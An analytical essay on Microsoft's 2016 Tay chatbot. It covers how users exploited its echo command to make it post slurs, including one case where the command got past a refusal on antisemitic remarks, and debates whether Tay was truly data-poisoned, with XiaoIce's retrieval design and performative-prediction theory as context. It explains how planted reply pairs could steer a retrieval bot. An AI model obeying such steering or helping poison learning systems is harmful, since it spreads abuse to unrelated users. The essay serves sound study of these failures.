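# Microsoft's Tay chatbot and how users can steer a system that learns from them

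## What Tay was and what happened in March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter in the voice of a 19-year-old American woman, on 23 March 2016. The company told the public that Tay would get smarter the more they talked to it. Within hours, users had got it to post racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after its first message, and the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised on 25 March.

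The episode became a standard example of a problem with systems that keep learning while the public uses them. Whoever supplies the material they learn from gains some influence over what they do later. People dispute how well Tay fits this description, because users had dictated many of its worst messages word for word.

### Chatbots and machine learning in 2016

The best-known talking programs at the time were assistants such as Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana. They could place a phone call or run a web search but, as NPR (2016) noted in a report on Tay, they could not hold much of a conversation. Facebook's assistant, M, needed a lot of human help. Programs made purely for chat had a longer history. Business Insider's *Microsoft just launched an artificial intelligence bot for teens* mentioned SmarterChild, which many people had talked to on AOL's instant messenger, and Olivia Taters,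 an earlier Twitter bot that wrote like a teenager.

None of these programs was nearly as fluent as present-day chatbots, but short messages helped them seem better than they were. Russell Thomas, in an early analysis of Tay on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), noted that readers tend to overlook a muddled meaning in a short sentence or supply a sensible one themselves.

A programmer can build a chatbot from hand-written rules that specify how to answer what a user types. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), an essay on Tay, explains that conversation is too unpredictable for rules alone to cover. Designers therefore turned to machine learning, in which a program derives general patterns from many examples. The result is a model, which contains numbers called weights that determine its output for any input. Training adjusts the weights until the output fits the examples.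 If "good, you?" often follows "how are you?" in the examples, training makes the model more likely to give that answer.

Deployment is the period in which the public uses a system. Training often ends before deployment begins, and the system's weights then stay fixed no matter what users type. Online learning instead updates a system repeatedly from data that arrives while it is in use, whether after every message or every few hours. A chatbot can also change during use even if its weights are fixed, for instance by storing facts about a user or phrases to repeat later.

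Filtering means removing or blocking unwanted material. An operator can filter the training examples, so that the model never learns from certain content, or filter the output, so that certain content never reaches the public. A system that learns online, from new examples as they arrive, needs its training examples filtered continuously, because cleaning the original data before launch gives no protection against what users send afterwards.

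### Tay's persona, channels and data

Microsoft's research division built Tay with the Bing team. The name stood for "thinking about you". Lawyers for the singer Taylor Swift objected to the name, according to a 2019 book by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Carol Ann Browne, as reported by GeekWire. Microsoft's tagline described Tay as an artificial intelligence with "zero chill". The company aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24, whom the official site, as quoted by Snopes, described as the main users of mobile chat services in the United States. Tay used slang and had a favourite food, cookies "all day err day" (CNNMoney, 2016).

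People could talk to Tay on Twitter and on two messaging services, Kik and GroupMe. It also had accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. It could tell jokes and stories, play "would you rather", and rate pictures that users sent. In another game, it circled a face in a photograph and posted a caption over it. On its official site, Microsoft said Tay was for research on "conversational understanding", while a spokeswoman told CNNMoney that Tay was just for entertainment, though the company would use whatever it learned to inform future products.

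Microsoft prominently advertised that Tay would improve as people talked to it. "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", the company wrote on Tay's website, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, made the same promise to BuzzFeed News before the release. Walker (2016), in the magazine Reason, quoted a fuller version of London's remark, in which she said that getting smarter meant Tay would speak to a user in a "more appropriate" way.

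Those sentences can describe two different designs. In one, the bot keeps a profile of each person and adjusts its replies to that person alone. Tay did something like this. According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, it tracked a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, postal code and relationship status where the user had shared them, and could build a simple profile, which the user could delete. Microsoft might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year. Fortune (2016) also reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. In the other design, what one person types changes the replies that everybody receives, so a hostile user can spoil other people's conversations as well as their own. CNNMoney described Tay after the event as one central program that picked up new language from the people who talked to it, which is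 the second design, but Microsoft's own wording neither confirms this nor rules it out.

Microsoft said it had built Tay by "mining relevant public data" and adding material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. It said it had anonymised the public data and "modeled, cleaned and filtered" it. It did not say where the data came from, how much there was or what the cleaning had removed.

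### XiaoIce

Tay had a Chinese forerunner, XiaoIce, which Microsoft released in 2014 and which worked similarly. Accounts that reached the West described it as a great success. A Santa Clara University essay comparing the two bots quoted a New York Times report that millions of young Chinese exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day, and that people often turned to it when they were heartbroken or had lost a job. Smith and Browne wrote, in a passage reproduced by Gizmodo, that a typical user talked with it for fifteen to twenty minutes. Banking, news and entertainment services in China built it into their platforms.

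Published figures for XiaoIce's audience do not agree. Microsoft put the number of users at 40 million, while Ars Technica, a technology news site, wrote in March 2016 of more than 40 million conversations. Both figures are unlikely to be right, because 40 million users who had chatted only once each would already account for 40 million conversations, and XiaoIce's users came back repeatedly. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that XiaoIce chatted with 15 million of its 40 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese social network. This could reconcile some of the counts if the larger number refers to people who followed the account, many of whom never wrote to it. Smith and Browne later put the number of users at six million. All of these figures describe a large service, but none is precise enough to rely on heavily.

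In his apology, Lee said that Microsoft's experience with XiaoIce had led it to try the same thing in a different culture. XiaoIce's record in China may have offered limited reassurance, because the bot operated where the state restricts speech, as New America observed, and a bot that takes its language from its surroundings will meet less political abuse on a censored network. Censorship may not be the whole explanation. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* noted that Microsoft had also released a similar bot in Japan, where no comparable censorship applies, and had seen nothing like Tay's failure there. Microsoft had shown some caution about the technology earlier in March, when Lee told a conference that the company was not ready to put the techniques behind XiaoIce into Cortana.

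### The day of the launch

Tay's first tweet was a greeting to the world. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) gives the time as 1:14 p.m. TechCabal is a Nigerian site, and if it was using Lagos time, the tweet went out at 8:14 a.m. in New York.

The best record of what followed comes from Thomas, who went through the archives of 4chan, a message board where people post anonymously and without registering. Its politics board, /pol/, attracts users who enjoy provoking public figures and institutions. The first thread there about Tay, titled "Tay - New AI from Microsoft", began at 11:00. Thomas did not give a time zone, though he stamped the updates to his own post in Pacific time. The thread therefore started a little under three hours after the launch if the time was Eastern, or nearly six hours after it if the time was Pacific.

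For the rest of that day's working hours, the board's users baited Tay more or less at random. Thomas found no sign that they knew anything about how it worked, and he judged that they did it no lasting harm in that period, although they got plenty of replies that amused them. At about 16:50, a Twitter user stumbled on the function that mattered most, an undocumented echo command. If a user wrote "repeat after me" followed by some text, Tay would post that text. At 16:55, somebody posted instructions for the command on /pol/, with an example to prove that it worked.

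From then on, anyone who had read the instructions could make a verified Microsoft account post any sentence. BuzzFeed News reported that when one user tried to provoke an antisemitic remark, Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues. The same user then used the echo command to get the remark, so some safeguard applied to ordinary conversation but did not cover text sent through that command.

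Others saw the results and joined in, including users of 8chan, a similar board. They also found the picture game and got Tay to circle and caption Hitler's face, as it had done with other celebrities and politicians. The messages that evening included racial slurs, Holocaust denial, praise of Hitler and calls for a race war. Some abused real people by name. The game developer Zoe Quinn, already the target of a long harassment campaign, posted a screenshot of a sexual insult that Tay had sent.

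Not all of this came through the echo command, and Tay's posts did not express a consistent point of view. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a cult and a cancer and had also posted "i love feminism now". Tay also both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, and no user had told it to repeat either of the two remarks about her that The Verge quoted.

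Tay signed off shortly after midnight, New York time, with a message that it needed sleep after so many conversations. It had by then tweeted more than 96,000 times. (A later account from IEEE Spectrum, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, gives 95,000.) Over 16 hours, 96,000 tweets come to 6,000 an hour, or 100 a minute:

96,000 ÷ (16 × 60) = 100.

What human supervision could have achieved depends on that rate. Azeem Azhar, a writer on artificial intelligence whom Fortune (2016) quoted the day after the launch, suggested that Microsoft could have moderated Tay by hand for the first few days, "even if that had meant slower responses". If a moderator needed five seconds to read and approve a message, one person could clear 12 a minute, and Microsoft would have needed nine people working without a pause. Five seconds is optimistic, since many replies make sense only beside the message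 they answer. "Yes, I agree" is harmless or vile depending on the question. At 15 seconds a message, Microsoft would have needed 25 people at any moment, or about 50 over two eight-hour shifts. A company of its size could have paid for that, but replies would have been delayed whenever traffic ran above the average, and this estimate covers only Twitter, not the other places where Tay was talking.

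Checking messages after they had gone out would have cost less but been much less useful. A team running one hour behind would have left about 6,000 unread tweets in public view at any time. The echo command circulated for a good part of the day. At its average rate, Tay would have sent about 43,000 tweets between the posting of the instructions and the sign-off if Thomas's times are Eastern, or about 25,000 if they are Pacific. Nobody has established what share of them was offensive.

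Accounts differ on when Microsoft began deleting Tay's tweets. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, says that Microsoft deleted tweets first and shut Tay down when that proved insufficient. The Verge reported at the time that the company began cleaning up the timeline on the morning of 24 March, after Tay had signed off. Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft axes chatbot that learned a little too much online* reported that most of the account's messages were gone by that afternoon, and Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported that Microsoft had also blocked users who had egged the bot on. The deletions also affected later research. Screenshots of the worst tweets had already spread widely, but the people who provoked those tweets had taken many of the screenshots, often leaving out the message Tay was replying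 to.

### Filters and prepared answers

Microsoft released Tay with some safeguards, although many people believe it had none. People at the company told BuzzFeed News that the bot had some filters for vulgarity. Separately, Ars Technica reported that Tay gave safe, prewritten answers to questions about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold, so someone at Microsoft had evidently drawn up a list of dangerous subjects.

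Gamergate was apparently another. This was an online campaign, begun in 2014, whose participants harassed Quinn and other women in the games industry in the name of ethics in games journalism. Several users who raised it got almost identical replies, which condemned Gamergate and declared all genders equal. Thomas thought a fixed rule had overridden whatever the bot would otherwise have generated. Abby Ohlheiser of the Washington Post suggested instead that Microsoft's staff had begun to edit or steer Tay's replies during the day. Either could explain why the replies were so similar, but the same reply from the first hour after launch would favour Thomas's explanation.

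Some users objected to the real or supposed editing, protesting under the hashtag #JusticeForTay that Microsoft was interfering with what the bot had become and should let it learn for itself. TechCabal reported a different argument, that the offensive tweets should stay up as a reminder of how dangerous artificial intelligence could get.

Critics at the time said that a longer list would have prevented much of the damage. MIT Technology Review, citing Azhar, suggested that Tay could have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust" or "genocide", or given a stock reply. Such a list catches some failures if it checks the user's message as well as the bot's. Tay answered "It was made up" when asked whether the Holocaust had happened. A vulgarity filter would not stop that reply, because the words are offensive only as an answer to that question. But lists also fail when users misspell words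 or insult people in ordinary vocabulary, and blocking every sensitive term would have left a bot for young adults unable to discuss the news. The echo command was a simpler case, since Microsoft could have removed it or run its text through the same checks as everything else.

It is least clear whether Microsoft filtered anything Tay retained from users' messages. Microsoft described the data it had used to build the bot as "modeled, cleaned and filtered." CNNMoney concluded that the same process did not seem to apply to what Tay picked up after launch. That is a reasonable inference from Tay's output, but we cannot tell from output alone whether the bot lacked a filter on what it learned or on what it said.

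### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's account of the failure changed within two days. In its first statement, on the morning of 24 March, the company said that Tay was "a machine learning project" and that as it learned, some of its responses were inappropriate and reflected the kinds of interactions some people were having with it. In a second statement, which TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it* printed, Microsoft dropped the remark about learning and described "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

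In a post on 25 March, Lee wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for tweets that did not represent what the company stood for or how it had designed Tay. He said a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in the bot, but he did not say what the vulnerability was. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", for which it took full responsibility. It would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

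Thomas's timeline supports the word "coordinated" only in the weak sense that people on a message board shared a target and, later, a working method. It does not show that they had a plan. The baiting before 16:50 was haphazard, the echo command was discovered by accident, and many of those who joined in afterwards were copying what they had just seen on Twitter. Walker doubted that the result had required any coordination, given how many people enjoy making a machine say something outrageous. In his 2019 book, Smith described the culprits as a "small group of American pranksters", a phrase that Dazed quoted, but neither he nor Lee gave the number of accounts or their share of the traffic, which are the figures needed to judge how few people can steer a learning system.

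Thomas also disputed Lee's explanation that Microsoft had failed to imagine this particular abuse. He suspected ordinary bad quality control. He guessed that developers had added the echo command for their own use in early testing and that nobody had removed it before release. If so, a routine check of the software's functions would have found the problem, and nobody would have needed to predict how trolls behave. Thomas had no access to Tay's code and admitted that he might be wrong. BuzzFeed News described the same function as a game, which would make it a deliberate part of the product. Caroline Sinders, a designer of conversational software, thought the distinction mattered little. She argued that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw", whoever does the teaching.

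### The accidental return

Tay's account became public again in the early hours of 30 March, American time, a week after the launch. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then began to post "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. According to Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again*, the sentence was probably an automatic reply to anyone who sent messages too quickly, and Tay had apparently sent it to itself. Each copy mentioned Tay's own username, so it counted as a new incoming message and triggered another copy.

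Fortune (2016) reported that the messages filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The account had a little over 50,000 during Tay's first release, so the scandal had roughly quadrupled its audience. Microsoft made the account private and said it had activated Tay on Twitter by mistake during testing, according to a statement carried in The Independent's *TayTweets*. The loop was caused by a fault in a fixed rule and required neither a hostile user nor learning. That it reached the public suggests Microsoft was not handling the bot carefully enough even after the apology. Tay never returned, and Microsoft released a successor called Zo in December 2016.

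### What Microsoft never disclosed

On launch day Microsoft did not say which techniques it had used, but it told CIO it would give more detail at its Build conference the next week. After the shutdown it declined to tell NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm. Three years later, the most specific description of the training data that New America could find was "public data".

Gaps in the public record leave the central question open. Microsoft has not published Tay's code or a complete log of its tweets with the messages that prompted them. It has not said whether the bot's weights changed on 23 March or, if they did, how often they were updated and whether the updates drew on everyone's messages. Nor has it said whether Tay stored users' phrases for reuse with other people, which would have had a similar effect without training. The origin of the echo command and the role of staff in the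 day's replies are also unconfirmed.

Later official descriptions have not filled these gaps. In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the American government, published the Adversarial Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. Its entry on Tay classes the episode as poisoned training data. The source it lists is Lee's 2016 apology, in which he described an attack and a vulnerability but not the mechanism.

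## Did Tay learn what it said?

The Adversarial Threat Matrix calls Tay a case of poisoned training data, which is correct only if users' messages changed what the bot later wrote to other people. Tay's offensive tweets alone do not establish this, because a chatbot can reproduce a user's words in several ways, most of which involve no learning.

### How a user's words come out of a chatbot

The simplest way to make a chatbot say something is to have it repeat the words on command, as Tay's echo command allowed. Repeating text doesn't change a program's later replies unless the program also stores the text. Russell Thomas argued on the blog Exploring Possibility Space that the function was a hand-written rule, because software that learns to chat is poorly suited to obeying orders. He later found "repeat after me" among the rules for ALICE, a chatbot from the 1990s.

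A chatbot can also search a collection of old messages for one similar to the user's, then send the reply that somebody once gave to it. If a user writes "i hate mondays", the chatbot may find an old exchange that began "mondays are the worst" and send the reply that followed. The chatbot then seems to have picked up the user's attitude, although a stranger wrote the reply months earlier.

Many chatbots also compute each reply from the current conversation, usually the last message or the last few, so leading questions produce answers that match them. The weights do not change, and the effect ends with the conversation.

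Finally, an update can make certain words more likely for everyone. An early program called Mark V. Shaney, which posted to internet discussion groups in 1984, chose each word by how often it had followed the preceding words in its source text. Suppose the source text of such a program contains "cats are" 100 times, followed by "great" in 90 cases and "awful" in 10. The program will write "cats are awful" 10% of the time. If the operator adds 100 messages in which users say that cats are awful, the share becomes

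(10 + 100) ÷ (100 + 100) = 55%.

Anyone who raises the subject now gets the hostile ending more often than not, even if they never sent one themselves. Neural networks, the usual kind of model today, use weights instead of counts, but training them on the same messages shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

Such updates are online learning if the operator makes them repeatedly during deployment. Adding new messages to a shared memory also counts as online learning. The system looks up text from past conversations in this memory when it answers other users, so it can repeat one user's remark to another without any change to its weights.

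### Three tests

Outsiders could not inspect Tay's weights or stored data, but they could see its output and test it in three ways. Does the content appear when nobody in the conversation has asked for it or suggested it? Does it reach users who never supplied it? Does it persist after the people who supplied it have left? The table gives the expected answers for words that users first send after launch.

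| How the words come back | Unprompted? | To users who never supplied them? | After the senders leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo command | No | No | No |
| Current conversation | Later in the same exchange | Only to others in the same thread | No |
| Fixed collection | Only if it already held them | Only if it already held them | Only if it already held them |
| Shared memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
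| Updated weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests are harder to use than they look because a bot built from a fixed collection of material, some of it offensive, can insult strangers unprompted on its first morning, before anybody has tried to corrupt it. So can a model whose weights stopped changing before launch. Showing that a bot learned something therefore requires tracing the content to users, for instance by finding a distinctive phrase that the bot never produced until people began sending it. Thousands of people read echoed slurs on Tay's public page or in screenshots, but that does not mean Tay had sent them those slurs as answers.

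### The claim that users changed Tay's data

The most influential account that says Tay learned from users is in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that grew out of the Adversarial Threat Matrix. In case AML.CS0009, MITRE describes four steps. Users could reach Tay through Twitter messages. Tay used its conversations with them as training data. Users skewed that data towards racist and offensive language by repeatedly using the echo command. Tay's algorithms then "began to learn to generate reprehensible material", which the bot repeated unprompted to "innocent users". If this is correct, Tay passed the first two tests and, given the skewed data, probably the third. But MITRE's four steps include no example tweets.

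The 2020 entry on Tay in the Adversarial Threat Matrix made a weaker claim than MITRE's current wording does. It described poisoned training data leading Tay to generate more reprehensible material, but did not mention the echo command or innocent users. Besides Peter Lee's apology, it listed one source, IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). According to that article, Tay had "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, for example when a user "innocently" asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. MITRE's current wording is so similar that it probably came from this article. The article gave no other example of unprompted repetition, so MITRE's claim may be based on a single tweet.

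The best reason to take the matrix's entry on Tay seriously is that Microsoft helped to write the matrix, and its staff may have known things about Tay that the company never published. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported that Microsoft had "mined its experience with the Tay chatbot" for the project. However, the compilers named no reporter for Tay and listed the two public articles, whereas for a test that Microsoft ran on its own Azure service, they named Microsoft as the reporter and listed no outside source. This difference suggests that they had no internal evidence about Tay.

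Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) presented the matrix as a tool to help security analysts detect and respond to threats. Analysts need to know that hostile users can corrupt a system that trains on their messages. Researchers have since demonstrated this in experiments, so the warning is sound even if Tay is a poor example.

Other writers relied on Microsoft's publicity. Walker concluded from Microsoft's promise that Tay would get smarter that the bot must have drawn on racist remarks when answering other people. That does not follow, because the promise was ambiguous and a product can fail to do what its makers promised. Microsoft's statements provide little evidence either way. It mentioned learning in the first, but in the second, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, it mentioned only abuse of Tay's "commenting skills", which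 is consistent with use of the echo command.

Sources have continued to disagree about whether Tay learned what it said. Quartz wrote at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had "learned". Two years later, Metz and Collins's New York Times article *To give AI the gift of gab, Silicon Valley needs to offend* attributed the episode largely to "a simple design flaw", namely that Tay repeated what people said to it. Yet Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* states as fact that Tay learned directly from Twitter users, and INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists Tay first among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning.

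### Offensive replies without the echo command

The Verge searched Tay's tweets while many were still online and found that users had dictated many of the nastiest ones, but that some of the "weirder" ones were unprompted. Business Insider likewise reported in *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016) that people had used the echo command to get offensive comments in "some — but not all" instances. It thought a call for genocide was probably an echo.

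Several of the remaining examples were answers to leading messages. Tay denied the Holocaust when a user asked whether it had happened, and it expressed agreement with the "Fourteen Words", a white-supremacist slogan. In such exchanges the user supplies the subject and often the opinion. A bot trained on ordinary chat, in which people tend to agree with each other, can answer "yes" or "it was made up" without retaining anything from earlier users.

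The reply about Gervais is harder to explain this way. During an unremarkable conversation with Tay, the user asked, "is Ricky Gervais an atheist?" Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." Thomas found the exchange in Google's stored copy of the Twitter thread and confirmed that the user had not used "repeat after me" to produce the reply. The question explains why Tay mentioned Gervais and atheism, but not why it mentioned Hitler or totalitarianism.

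Thomas thought the sentence looked typical of a program drawing on a large body of text. He suggested that if Tay had been asked whether Gervais was a Christian, it might have said that Gervais had learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. The program fills the same pattern with names and ideas that often occur near the subject of the question. People were bringing Hitler into online arguments about atheism long before March 2016, so Tay could have got the association from its original data or from the many users who were writing to it about Hitler that day. The tweet fits both explanations, so IEEE Spectrum was wrong to treat it as proof that trolls had taught Tay the language.

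A reporter for MIT Technology Review had a similar experience. Ben Rubin, the founder of a video-streaming company, had asked Tay to summarise a Wikipedia article. The reporter joined the thread and remarked that Tay had already failed to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music or Taylor Swift's. Tay replied to both of them by accusing Swift of rape. Swift's name was already in the thread, but neither of them had suggested the accusation. The offensive part of the exchange therefore passes the first two tests. But nobody has traced the accusation to another user, so the exchange does not show that Tay learned it after launch.

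Tay's contradictory tweets about feminism and Caitlyn Jenner are weak evidence that it was drawing on older data rather than on what users said to it. A large body of public text contains both praise and abuse of almost any celebrity, so a program that draws on it will produce both. A bot that had learned from a day of one-sided abuse should have produced more abuse than praise. But Tay also talked to many friendly users, so learning from everyone could have produced the same mixture.

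### The search for reused text

Thomas initially believed that Tay had learned from the trolls. In the first version of his post, he wrote that text sent through the echo command had entered Tay's language system, and that Tay reused it more and more as the trolls kept talking. At 5:25 p.m. Pacific time the same day, he added that he now thought this was wrong. He had searched and found no case of Tay later using planted text. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated such text only immediately after the command, and trolls then spread the results through retweets and screenshots.

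He also doubted some of the evidence on the other side. Several pictures in Business Insider's article showed the tweet with no command before it. They appeared to be images that trolls had posted on social media, not captures of the original threads, so the command could have been cropped out.

How much his failure to find reuse proves depends on how much he could search. Microsoft had already deleted most of the tweets, and he did not say how many he had read. Suppose that a fraction *f* of Tay's 96,000 tweets reused planted text. Somebody who read *n* tweets at random would miss every case with probability

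(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If one tweet in 100 reused planted text, a reader of 200 tweets would have a 13% chance of seeing none of them. If one in 1,000 did, or about 96 tweets in all, the chance would be 82%. Widespread reuse would probably have been noticed, especially as people saved the most shocking tweets, but a few dozen cases could easily have been missed.

Nobody could test on 23 March whether Tay's behavior would persist without the hostile users, because they stayed until it signed off. Its accidental return a week later came closest to a test. According to Know Your Meme, the account sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. Press accounts describe a tweet about drugs and the looping complaint about speed, but no return of the racist material. This is only slight evidence against lasting change, because the loop took up most of the output. Microsoft had also been adjusting the bot in the meantime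 and could have restored an older version or added filters.

### Replies that were older than Tay

In *TayAndYou*, machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity argued that Tay had been "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". He showed that one apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. He said that most of the replies that drew attention, whether clever or offensive, would probably turn out to be almost exact repeats of older messages. He thought that Tay's original data already contained the abuse, and that it was entirely possible the bot had done no online learning.

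Merity guessed that Tay used a recurrent neural network, which reads the preceding message and then produces a reply word by word. Google researchers had built one not long before and trained it on film and television subtitles. When they asked it about the purpose of existence, it answered, "to find out what happens when we get to the planet earth". Journalists treated such lines as a machine's thoughts, but Merity said the program was essentially generating film quotations. Such a network can reproduce a training example almost word for word if it has overfitted, meaning it has memorised particular examples instead of finding general patterns. Near-copies of old tweets could therefore come from either an overfitted network or a search through stored messages.

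Merity's argument explains more of the evidence than the poisoning account does, including the offensive replies that users had not dictated, the contradictions between them, and how quickly they appeared. It also implies that Microsoft had not cleaned its public data as thoroughly as it claimed. But Merity published one matching pair and no count, so his claim about most of the notable replies is an estimate. An old tweet might also have reached Tay through a new conversation, if a user sent it an old joke that day. Even if Merity was right about where the famous replies came from, Tay could have been learning from its users at the same time.

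An anonymous commenter on Thomas's post, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft Research, wrote that Tay had nothing to do with AI and was "a search engine". This would explain the copied tweets. The claim deserves little weight, because nobody has confirmed the commenter's identity and the design may have changed before release. Even if true, it would not settle whether Tay learned from users, since a search engine may or may not add new messages to what it searches.

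### How XiaoIce used its conversations

Microsoft published the design of XiaoIce, the chatbot most closely related to Tay. Gizmodo, summarising the 2019 book by Brad Smith and Carol Ann Browne, wrote of Tay that Microsoft had "originally introduced the bot as XiaoIce" in China. If so, Tay was a version of XiaoIce for another market, and XiaoIce's design is a reasonable but not conclusive guide to Tay's.

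*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that relied heavily on a database of stored conversation, in which each message was paired with the reply to it. When a user wrote something, XiaoIce first used the conversation so far to fill in missing context, for instance by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It then searched the database by keywords and by meaning, retrieved up to 400 possible replies, and ranked them to choose one.

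Microsoft first filled XiaoIce's database with human conversations from social networks, forums and news comments. After releasing the bot in May 2014, it also added XiaoIce's own conversations with users, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. By then, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. Text from one person's chat could later appear in another's, so in this sense XiaoIce had a shared memory and learned online.

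The bot also kept a working memory of each conversation, which started empty. The first generation relied on retrieval. The fifth, in August 2017, added a neural network that could compose new replies, 17 months after Tay. If Tay's design followed the versions of XiaoIce that existed in early 2016, its near-copies more likely came from a search through stored messages than from the network Merity had in mind.

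A design like XiaoIce's would also have made the echo command more dangerous than it looked. In an ordinary chat the user writes one half of each pair and the bot writes the other, but "repeat after me" let the user dictate both. If Tay saved its conversations as XiaoIce did, anyone could have planted a reply of their choice, and Tay might have sent it to the next person who wrote something similar. One such pair could be enough, because a search returns the closest match however many unrelated messages surround it. In the example about cats, by contrast, hostile messages had to outnumber the existing ones. The possibility of planting replies this way makes MITRE's account technically plausible.

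There are two reasons to doubt that Tay reused what users typed. First, Zhou and colleagues wrote that Microsoft filtered XiaoIce's stored pairs to remove inappropriate content and keep only replies that suited the bot's personality. A similar filter on Tay's conversations would have caught most of the planted slurs, although Tay's output gives little reason to think Microsoft applied one carefully. Second, Tay ran for 16 hours, and the echo command was public for only part of that time. If Microsoft added new conversations to the collection every night or every week, nothing users typed on 23 March could have come back before Tay went offline. If it added them within minutes, Tay could have reused them for hours.

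### What logs would settle

Public evidence shows that the echo command produced many of the worst tweets and that Tay also sent offensive replies without it, some to people who had done nothing to invite them. Most of those other replies probably came from material Microsoft had collected before launch, combined with whatever the user had just written. This explanation requires no unproven mechanism, and Merity's duplicate is direct evidence for it in one case. Nobody has published comparable evidence that Tay learned from users, such as a phrase that it first received from one user on 23 March and later sent, unprompted, to another. Tay could still have learned on a small scale, or in ways that had not yet affected its replies when Microsoft shut it down.

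With a complete log of messages, an investigator could list distinctive phrases that users sent that day and that were absent from the launch data, then look for them in Tay's replies to people who had never used them. A record of when Microsoft changed the weights or added to the stored collection would show whether Tay could have learned those phrases before it repeated them. Saved copies of Tay from the start and the end of the day would be the best evidence. An investigator could ask each copy the same 10,000 questions, with no conversation history and no echo command. If the first copy gave 200 hostile answers and the second gave about the same number, users had not measurably changed Tay's answers to those questions. If the second gave 2,000, users had almost certainly changed them, provided that Microsoft's staff had made no changes of their own.

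Ordinary logs can be enough to trace what a small bot has learned. Thomas quoted a developer's post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, about a chatbot that turned "casually racist" a day or two after activation. The developer used the logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later the bot still made occasional racist remarks, so it also passed the test of persistence. Microsoft could have run the same check on Tay in 2016, but it limited how long it kept conversations to one year, so they may no longer exist.

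## The difference between passive feedback and deliberate steering

Passive feedback is change in a learning system caused by users who react to it without trying to change it. For example, if a chatbot trains on its own conversations, and people reply more warmly to its jokes than to its facts, it will gradually joke more. Deliberate steering means choosing what to send a learning system so that its later behaviour moves towards what the sender wants. When people steer a system through its training data against the operator's wishes, security researchers call it data poisoning.

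Passive feedback and deliberate steering can leave a model with the same habits, but they call for different responses. If passive feedback has made a chatbot joke too much, the operator can change what the chatbot trains on, and users will carry on as before. People who are deliberately steering the chatbot are likely to look for another way to reach their goal.

### How a model changes its own training data

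Standard machine-learning theory assumes that a model has no effect on the data it learns from. That is reasonable for forecasting rain, which a forecast can't change, but not for forecasting which borrowers will default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a loan applicant whom a bank's model rates as risky. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and its records then appear to confirm the forecast.

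They called such predictions performative and wrote the process as a rule for retraining:

θ(t+1) = arg min E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θ(t)).

Here θ (theta) stands for a model's weights, and θ(t) for the weights deployed in round t. D(θ(t)) is the distribution of data that arises while people use that model, meaning which examples turn up and how often, and z is one example from it. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly a model with weights θ does on z, and E takes the average over all the examples. "Arg min" picks the weights with the lowest average loss. In each round, the operator collects the data that results from deploying the current model and fits the next model to it.

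Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, use online video as an example. A site gives a prominent place to a video that it expects visitors to like, so more of them click on it. Suppose that 20% of visitors would click on a certain video if the site predicted no clicks at all and buried it. Suppose also that each extra percentage point in the prediction adds half a point to the share who click. If the loss is the squared error, the best-fitting prediction is simply the share who clicked in the last round, so

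θ(t+1) = 0.2 + 0.5 θ(t).

A first prediction of 20% leads 30% of visitors to click. The site retrains and predicts 30%, which leads 35% to click, then 37.5%, and so on towards 40%. The predictions settle there because a prediction of 40% leads exactly 40% to click. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, where retraining a model on the data it produces gives the same model back. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss curves steeply and smoothly enough and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. In the video example, "weakly" means that raising the prediction by one percentage point raises the click rate by less than one point.

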